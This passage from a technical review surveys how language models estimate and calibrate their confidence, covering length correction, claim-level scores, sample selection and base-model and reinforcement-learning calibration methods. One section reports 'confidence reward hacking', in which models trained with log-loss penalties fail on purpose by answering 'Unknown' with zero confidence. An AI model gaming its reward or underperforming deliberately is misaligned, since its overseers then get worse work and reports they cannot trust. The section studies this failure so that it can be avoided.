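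AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

This formula holds exactly when right and wrong answers are equally common. With p = 0.1, AUROCs of 0.8 and 0.7 become 0.74 and 0.66. Both move toward 0.5, but their order stays the same. Errors that depend on length, style or vocabulary can reverse the order, because they raise the AUROC of some scores and lower that of others.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also measured how much a researcher could improve a method's apparent performance by choosing the measure of correctness. When they averaged over several judges, the probability of the single most likely answer ranked in the top three of 14 scores in 37.5% of their question-answering tests. With the most favorable measure for each test, that share rose to 68.8%.

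Even with the averaged judges, answer length was among the top three scores in 31.2% of tests, compared with 25.0% for P(True) and 12.5% for semantic entropy without a length correction. This conflicts with Santilli and colleagues, who found length to be the worst score under a judge. The studies used different models and questions, and in some of them longer answers may in fact be wrong more often. Either way, a new uncertainty score should have to outperform a token count.

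The choice of quality measure can matter just as much for summaries. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, one uncertainty score compares a summary's probability with and without the article. For Stable LM, this score's PRR was 0.61 with ROUGE-L as the quality measure, far above that of every other score, but only 0.04 with AlignScore. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues suspect that the problem is with ROUGE-L.

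Dividing uncertainty by length does not remove the effect of length. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) studied base models on translation, news summaries and grade-school math. With Llama 3.1 8B, whole-output uncertainty rose with length, as expected, but per-token uncertainty fell. On one German–English set, the slopes on normalized scales were 0.445 and −0.076, respectively. Averaging overcorrects, probably because many of the extra tokens in a long text are easy to predict.

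They correct for this by fitting a straight line that predicts uncertainty from length, then subtracting the prediction from each output's uncertainty. Suppose the line predicts 5 nats plus 0.5 per token. A 40-token translation with an uncertainty of 25 nats matches its prediction, so its corrected score is 0. A 20-token translation with 18 nats is 3 above its prediction of 15, so its corrected score is 3. The shorter translation is therefore more suspicious, despite its lower raw score.

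On translation, the correction raised the average PRR of whole-output probability by 0.09 when COMET measured quality. It made no difference to a score based on word overlap between samples, which depends little on length. For Llama, the highest PRR from any score rose most on one language pair, from 0.45 to 0.59. On summaries, the average gain was at most 0.03.

The correction assumes that length is unrelated to quality. The researchers consider this true of translation, although 45 of the 72 trends between length and quality in their tables are statistically significant. The trends are small, at most 0.18 in either direction. In math, accuracy clearly fell as solutions got longer, perhaps because harder problems need more steps. Removing the whole effect of length there would discard useful information, so the researchers fit a second line, for quality against length, and add that trend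 back, which requires some graded examples.

### Confidence in single claims

If a long answer contains 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, one will be false on average, and the whole answer will be free of errors only 36% of the time. A reader cannot tell from a single score for the answer which claim to check.

Sampling works poorly here, because another sample may not mention the claim at all. Token probabilities have a different weakness, since they mix doubt about a fact with doubt about what to mention next. Suppose a model writes that someone "was born in 1867", and the probabilities after "in" were 0.5 for "1867", 0.3 for "1868" and 0.2 for "Warsaw". Only "1868" contradicts the claim. A method called claim-conditioned probability ignores alternatives that change the subject and divides the probability of those that keep the meaning by the probability of those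 that keep or contradict it:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625

It does this for each token in the claim and multiplies the results.

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues tested claim-level scores on biographies of 100 people written by chat models in four languages. GPT-4 split the texts into claims and checked each one. People who rechecked a sample agreed with it on 98% of the English claims and 89% of those in the other languages. The table gives the AUROC for finding unsupported claims:

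| Model and language | Claim-conditioned probability | Plain probability of the claim | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, English | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Jais 13B, English | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Jais 13B, Arabic | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Vikhr 7B, Russian | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Yi 6B, Chinese | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty helped in every case, but the best AUROC was only 0.74. In at least a quarter of comparisons, an unsupported claim received a lower uncertainty score than a supported one. All four models are small by current standards, and the texts are all biographies, which contain many rare facts that language models tend to get wrong. Claims in one answer also depend on each other. If a model gives someone the wrong profession early on, it may then generate a matching false career with high confidence.

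### Open-ended chat replies

None of the benchmarks above tests whether uncertainty predicts a judge's rating of an open-ended chat reply. Tan and colleagues' study of Llama 2 7B, described in the previous section, comes closest. Individual answers that were more probable under the base model tended to get higher helpfulness scores from a reward model. Part of this link may arise because easy prompts get answers that are both more probable and more helpful.

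The best methods for factual questions probably also do worse here. They treat low agreement between responses as a sign of error, which makes sense only when good answers should resemble each other. Ou and colleagues point out that a request for a story or a conversation has many equally valid responses. If ten good poems about autumn each meant something different, semantic entropy would be at its maximum, and the degree matrix would also indicate high uncertainty.

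Some instructions, such as a word limit, are easier to study because a program can check them. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using text with such constraints, along with code and math problems, because the labels are then free of judges' bias. But a reply can satisfy every formal constraint and still be unhelpful, so these tests cover only part of what users want from a chat model.

### Choosing among several samples

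A program can generate several outputs for one prompt and keep the one with the best score, instead of discarding uncertain outputs. A score with a high PRR may still work poorly for this, because the PRR compares outputs for different prompts and can be high just because the score separates hard prompts from easy ones. Semantic entropy has the same value for every sample from one prompt, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

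Total probability gives each sample its own score, but it favors short outputs. Agreement among samples is usually a safer guide. When each answer is a single result, the program picks the most common one. For longer text, it can keep the sample most similar to the others. For example, three translations might have similarities of 0.8 between A and B, 0.6 between A and C, and 0.3 between B and C. Their average similarities to the other two are then 0.70 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.45 for C, so the program keeps A. This method is called minimum Bayes risk selection because it minimizes the expected loss if the samples represent the plausible right answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) builds uncertainty scores on the same idea, combining a model's probability for an output with the output's consistency with other samples.

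How much voting improves accuracy depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a model is right in 60% of its samples and always makes the same mistake in the rest. A vote among 15 samples is then right 79% of the time. If the model is right in 40% of samples, the vote is right 21% of the time, because most samples contain the shared mistake. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, voting doesn't improve accuracy. But if the wrong 60% are scattered over many different answers, the right answer usually gets the most votes with 40% of the samples. This happened in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments on grade-school math.

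A program can also use confidence to decide which sampled solutions to count in a vote. In Li and colleagues' experiments on math problems, counting only the most confident tenth of solutions raised accuracy after reinforcement learning but lowered it after supervised fine-tuning. Selection by confidence should therefore be tested on each model, even when the models were trained from the same starting point on the same problems.

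Sampling the same model more times cannot expose a mistake that it makes every time. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds a comparison with other models, using five chat models from different developers, each with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. A second model can reveal a consistent error if it answers differently, but models trained on similar text may make the same error.

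## Ways to recalibrate a chat model

A developer who wants to correct a chat model's confidence may have questions with known answers, access to the base model behind the chat model, or the means to train the chat model further. Each of these makes a different remedy possible:

| Remedy | What it needs | Calibration | Discrimination | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction fitted to labeled answers | Typical questions with known answers | Much better on similar questions | Little change | Unchanged |
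| Temperature fitted to the base model | Unlabeled questions and both models' token probabilities | Better, sometimes nearly as good as with labels | Little change | Unchanged |
| Reward for accurate confidence | Further training on questions that a program can grade | Much better, but less so on new kinds of questions | Usually better | About as accurate |

Changing the prompt requires none of these. For example, moving an answer into the user's message reduces the model's overconfidence in it.

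### Fitting a correction to labeled answers

A single temperature can calibrate an image classifier well, but it works less well for a chat model when the developer fits it to ordinary replies. Most tokens in a reply are not part of the answer, yet they dominate the fit, so the model can stay overconfident about the answer tokens.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, therefore trained a small extra network to predict a separate temperature for every token. Its input is the chat model's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits. The training data were general instructions with replies by GPT-4. Where the chat model's most probable token matched the reply, the network trained on ordinary log loss. Where it did not match, the target was an equal probability for every token in the vocabulary,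 which teaches the network to lower confidence in such places. The resulting ECEs were:

| Model | Test | No correction | One temperature | One temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
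| Llama 2 13B Chat | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |

The correction also worked on tests unrelated to its training data, although it lowered Qwen 7B Chat's ECE on TriviaQA only from 0.272 to 0.254. It doesn't change the order of the possible next tokens, so accuracy stays the same. It could change how answers rank by confidence, since each answer gets its own temperatures, but the paper reports no AUROC to measure this. For Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, the method had about the same ECE as a single temperature but a worse Brier score (0.200 against 0.185), so it probably separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

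Isotonic regression can correct stated confidence without token probabilities. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) asked twelve chat models for an answer and a confidence in the same reply. On SimpleQA, the models were right 8.5% to 32.9% of the time, with ECEs of 49.0% to 84.2%. They then fitted isotonic regression to graded answers from five of the models.

They judged the result by ECE and by a measure of their own, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which estimates what the confidence is worth to someone who can ignore an answer. Suppose a user accepts answers only at a confidence of at least t and scores them by the rule from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, under which a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t). The BAS averages the result over all values of t from 0 to 1. The user accepts an answer with confidence s whenever t is at most s, so the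 answer's average score is

s if it is right, and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong

A wrong answer scores −0.50 at a confidence of 0.7, −2.05 at 0.95 and −3.62 at 0.99. Someone who ignores every answer scores 0. The last column of the table is calculated from each model's accuracy p. It gives the expected BAS, p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), if every answer had confidence p.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | BAS before | BAS after | BAS at constant confidence |
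|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | 84.1% | 1.8% | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.9% | 88.6% | 3.6% | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12.0% | 64.2% | 6.0% | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 68.1% | 1.5% | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6% | 60.7% | 1.7% | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |

Isotonic regression nearly eliminated the calibration error, but the corrected confidence was only slightly more useful than ignoring the model, and about as useful as giving every answer the same confidence. These models were usually wrong on SimpleQA, and their stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Accurate confidence is therefore low for almost every answer, and most users should ignore all the answers. If Llama's confidence had separated right from wrong perfectly, its BAS would have equaled its accuracy, 0.194. Isotonic regression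 cannot produce that separation because it never ranks an answer above one that started with higher confidence.

This kind of correction is also specific to the questions used to fit it. Without any correction, Llama 3.3 answered 84.0% of the medical questions in MedQA correctly and had an ECE of 3.6%. A function fitted on SimpleQA would lower its high confidences to around 0.2, far too low for MedQA. Wu and colleagues found that a fairly small validation set gave most of the benefit.

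The same study tested a remedy that needs no labels, a prompt asking for three candidate answers with a probability for each. Llama's BAS rose from −2.97 to −0.25 and GPT-4o-mini's from −3.86 to −0.42, though ignoring the answers would still have been better. Accuracy and ranking hardly changed, so the gain came from less extreme confidence. The same was largely true when Tian and colleagues asked for several guesses in 2023. Having the models review their confidence in a second step made the BAS scores worse.

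### Using the base model as a reference

A developer who has the base model but no labeled answers can use the base model's probabilities instead, since they are often accurate. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called DACA. DACA runs both models on unlabeled multiple-choice questions and finds the temperature T that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

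This works well when both models choose the same option. If the chat model gives B a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.7, with the rest on A, the two match at T = 3.5. But suppose the base model gives 0.7 to A instead. No temperature can make the chat model prefer A. The closest it can get is 0.5 for each option, as T goes to infinity. Many such questions would raise the fitted temperature so far that the chat model became underconfident, so DACA leaves out all questions where the models disagree.

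Questions on which a chat model and its base model disagree can be a large share of the data. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, found a median disagreement rate of 28.9% on medical exam questions (MedMCQA) and 46.7% on math word problems (MathQA). They gradually added these questions back to the data used to fit the temperature. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell at first, was lowest with roughly 40% to 60% of them included, and then rose again. Disagreements push the temperature up, so a temperature fitted without them was apparently too low. This is plausible, because a chat model is probably right less often when its base model prefers another answer.

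SupportCal keeps all the questions but gives each disagreement a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = (base model's probability for the chat model's option ÷ base model's highest probability) × (average of the same ratio in other base models)

Suppose the chat model chooses B, while its base model gives 0.45 to A and 0.40 to B. The ratio of B's probability to A's is 0.89, and if this ratio averages 0.8 in the other base models, the weight is 0.89 × 0.8 = 0.71. If the base model instead gives 0.90 to A and 0.05 to B, the ratio is 0.06 and the question gets little weight. The other base models are included in case the ratio is high only because the chat model's own base model has no clear preference.

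On MedMCQA, 12 chat models had an average ECE of 5.1% with SupportCal, compared with 6.7% with DACA. On MathQA, the averages for seven models were 5.7% with SupportCal and 7.8% with DACA. SupportCal beat DACA on nearly every model, but by varying amounts. On MedMCQA, Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 50.4% without correction, 9.2% with DACA and 2.9% with SupportCal using two extra base models. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 23.1%, 3.0% and 2.8%.

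DiCal (called Dual-Align in an earlier version of the paper) handles disagreements between the base and chat models by comparing them layer by layer. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted the intermediate state at each layer into probabilities for the answer options. When the models agreed on the final answer, their probabilities stayed similar throughout and differed mainly in final confidence. When the models disagreed, their probabilities diverged sharply at an intermediate layer.

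From that layer on, DiCal measures how evenly the logit of the chosen answer is spread across the layers, using an entropy. It then fits one temperature with two goals: matching the base model's final probabilities and matching its entropy across layers. The more sharply the models diverge on a question, the more weight the second goal gets. The ECEs on MMLU were:

| Chat model | No correction | DACA | DiCal | Temperature fitted to labels |
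|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 7.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.7% | 5.1% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.8% | 16.8% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

DiCal came close to the labeled result without using labels. The researchers argue that this is because overconfident chat models settle on an answer too early and too rigidly, as they found that high confidence goes with low entropy across layers. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the method. Unusually large logits in the last layers would produce both high confidence and low entropy, so the entropy may just be another measure of how much post-training has inflated the logits.

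Neither paper compares DiCal with SupportCal. Both methods fit a single temperature, so they leave the answers unchanged and can do little to improve discrimination. Both also depend on a well-calibrated base model, and most of their tests use multiple-choice questions. *BaseCal*, by Tan, Yang and colleagues, feeds the chat model's answer to the base model and uses the average probability the base model gives the answer's tokens as the confidence. This requires running a second model, but it can also change how answers rank by confidence.

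### Rewarding accurate confidence

Further training, such as supervised fine-tuning, can teach a model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Xie and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning improved this ability in Qwen3 4B and cut the average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034. For models that have already been through reinforcement learning, they propose fine-tuning on the model's own outputs to restore reliable confidence.

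Another option is to make stated confidence part of the reward. Leng and colleagues' PPO-C did this with a formula that favors reports of 0 or 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead use the Brier score, in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, analyzes its uncertainty and states a confidence q. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

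z − (q − z)²

At a stated confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 0.1, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one −0.01. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting a confidence q equal to p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly 0, so the model cannot gain by giving one.

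However, RLCR rewards improvement on hard problems less than improvement on easy ones. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. An ordinary reward for correctness adds 0.10 in both cases. A model trained with RLCR might therefore learn less from hard problems, although the experiments did not show a clear loss of accuracy.

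Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model could not answer some questions reliably. A separate run used 15,000 math problems. They compared RLCR with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and with a second language model trained to judge the answers of the model this produced. The "New tasks" figures are averages over datasets outside the training domain.

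| Training questions and method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness plus judge | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
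| Math: none (base model) | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Math: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Math: correctness plus judge | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Math: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination, with about the same accuracy as the ordinary reward. On new tasks, its confidence was more reliable than the judge's, though its ECE was still high, at above 0.2. Its discrimination was less impressive within the training domain. On math, the judge had a much higher AUROC. On HotpotQA, the average token probability of answers from the model trained only for correctness had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's 0.69, but an ECE of 0.36.

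The reward mattered more for calibration than the written analysis of uncertainty. Without the analysis, the HotpotQA model's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The model rewarded only for correctness had an ECE of 0.34 even when prompted to analyze its uncertainty. Leaving out the analysis also cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

Better-calibrated confidence can also indirectly improve the answers. Sampling several answers to each question and weighting each vote by stated confidence gave higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote. The RLCR model was also less likely to give high confidence to several incompatible answers, but on new tasks its confidences in such answers still often added up to more than 1.

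### Penalties that make wrong answers pay

Log loss is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score, but it can't simply replace it in this reward. A right answer would earn 1 + ln q and a wrong one ln(1 − q). The best report is still q = p, and the expected reward is then

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns a reward of ln 1 = 0. An honest attempt with a 50% chance of success earns −0.19 on average, so the model does better by failing on purpose. This is true whenever the probability of success, p, is below about 0.65. As p rises from 0 to 0.27, the expected reward falls to its minimum of −0.31, so a small improvement in accuracy in that range lowers the reward.

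Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it happens in practice. Doubling RLCR's calibration penalty also makes it possible, since the expected reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct with different rewards and measured its accuracy on easy and hard HotpotQA questions, some with missing paragraphs, and on the easiest third of a set of math problems, DeepMath:

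| Reward | Deliberate failure pays below | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | Never | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| RLCR with doubled penalty | p = 0.50 | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness with log penalty | p = 0.65 | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score alone | p = 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model trained with the log penalty sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on hard questions, as the formula predicts. On another set of math problems, the log penalty lowered accuracy on the hard ones from 32.3% to 27.5%, and by less than two points on the easy ones, where the model was right about 95% of the time. When the log penalty was multiplied by 0.19, failing on purpose increased the reward only at very low confidence, and accuracy stayed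 close to that of training with the ordinary reward.

Accuracy can still fall after the incentive to fail is removed. Tan, Lin and colleagues also tested a reward with the same formula as the BAS, under which an honest attempt always has a positive expected value. Accuracy was mostly close to normal, but on the easy DeepMath problems it was 33.1%, compared with 53.1% for the correctness-only reward. One possible reason is that the expected reward rises very slowly when success is unlikely, with an increase from a 10% to a 20% chance adding only 0.016.

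### Confidence before and after reasoning

A reasoning model can estimate its chance of success before it starts a problem, or estimate how likely its answer is to be right once it has finished. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to do both. In training, the model attempts every problem several times. The target for the early estimate is the share of attempts that succeed, and the target for the final estimate is 1 if that attempt's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 6 of 10 attempts succeed, the early target is 0.6 for all ten.

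The researchers trained two models from the company Cohere on math problems and compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods. CoCA states its confidence only before reasoning. The table gives results on new problems from the same collection:

| Method | 7B ECE | 7B AUROC | 7B accuracy | 30B ECE | 30B AUROC | 30B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 78.9% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 83.3% |
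| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 82.6% |
| CoCA | 0.070 | 0.681 | 80.1% | 0.023 | 0.508 | 82.8% |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 81.7% |

CALIBER clearly improved both calibration and discrimination in the smaller model but hardly differed from RLCR in the larger one. With CoCA, the larger model had a very low ECE but almost no ability to separate right from wrong answers, much like Model A from the first section. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers used the same problems to choose which stage of training to report.

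That choice did not involve the other subjects in the tests. On trivia questions, CALIBER's ECE was 0.082 for the smaller model and 0.111 for the larger one, compared with 0.161 and 0.144 for RLCR. On SimpleQA, where both models answered only about 5% of questions correctly, CALIBER's ECEs were still 0.296 and 0.399. Swapping the two targets raised ECE on all three unfamiliar datasets for both models, which supports matching each target to the information available to the model at that point. But on the math problems, the smaller model's ECE was slightly lower with the targets swapped.

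### When a model uses only a few confidence values

CALIBER needed a warm-up stage that rewarded only the early estimate. Without it, the estimates collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that this problem is more general. Before any confidence training, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many answers were wrong.

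Reinforcement learning has trouble correcting this because it learns only from the values a model actually states. Let πᵢ be the probability of stating value i, uᵢ its expected reward and J the average reward over all values. The update to the logit of value i is then proportional to

πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model outputs a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of cases and 0.30 in the other 1%. Under the Brier score, the update reinforcing 0.30 is about 25 times smaller than if the model used both values equally often, because the model so rarely outputs 0.30.

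The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.7 for the right ones and 0.2 for the wrong ones, so the average target still equals the success rate of 0.4. They then select equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that training covers the whole scale. For wrong responses, they train the model only on the confidence statement, so it does not learn to imitate the reasoning.

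With Qwen3-8B, this preparation improved average ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods they tested, on eight math datasets and eight datasets from other areas. The results for RLCR were typical in direction:

| Training | Math accuracy | Math AUROC | Math ECE | Other accuracy | Other AUROC | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.657 | 0.469 |
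| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.713 | 0.182 |

On subjects outside mathematics, CalibSFT alone improved the model's calibration but made it worse at ranking its answers. Adding reinforcement learning after CalibSFT restored the ranking and lowered the ECE further, while accuracy barely changed from its starting level. After both stages, confidence and accuracy on these subjects still differed by an average of 18 percentage points, about twice the gap in mathematics.
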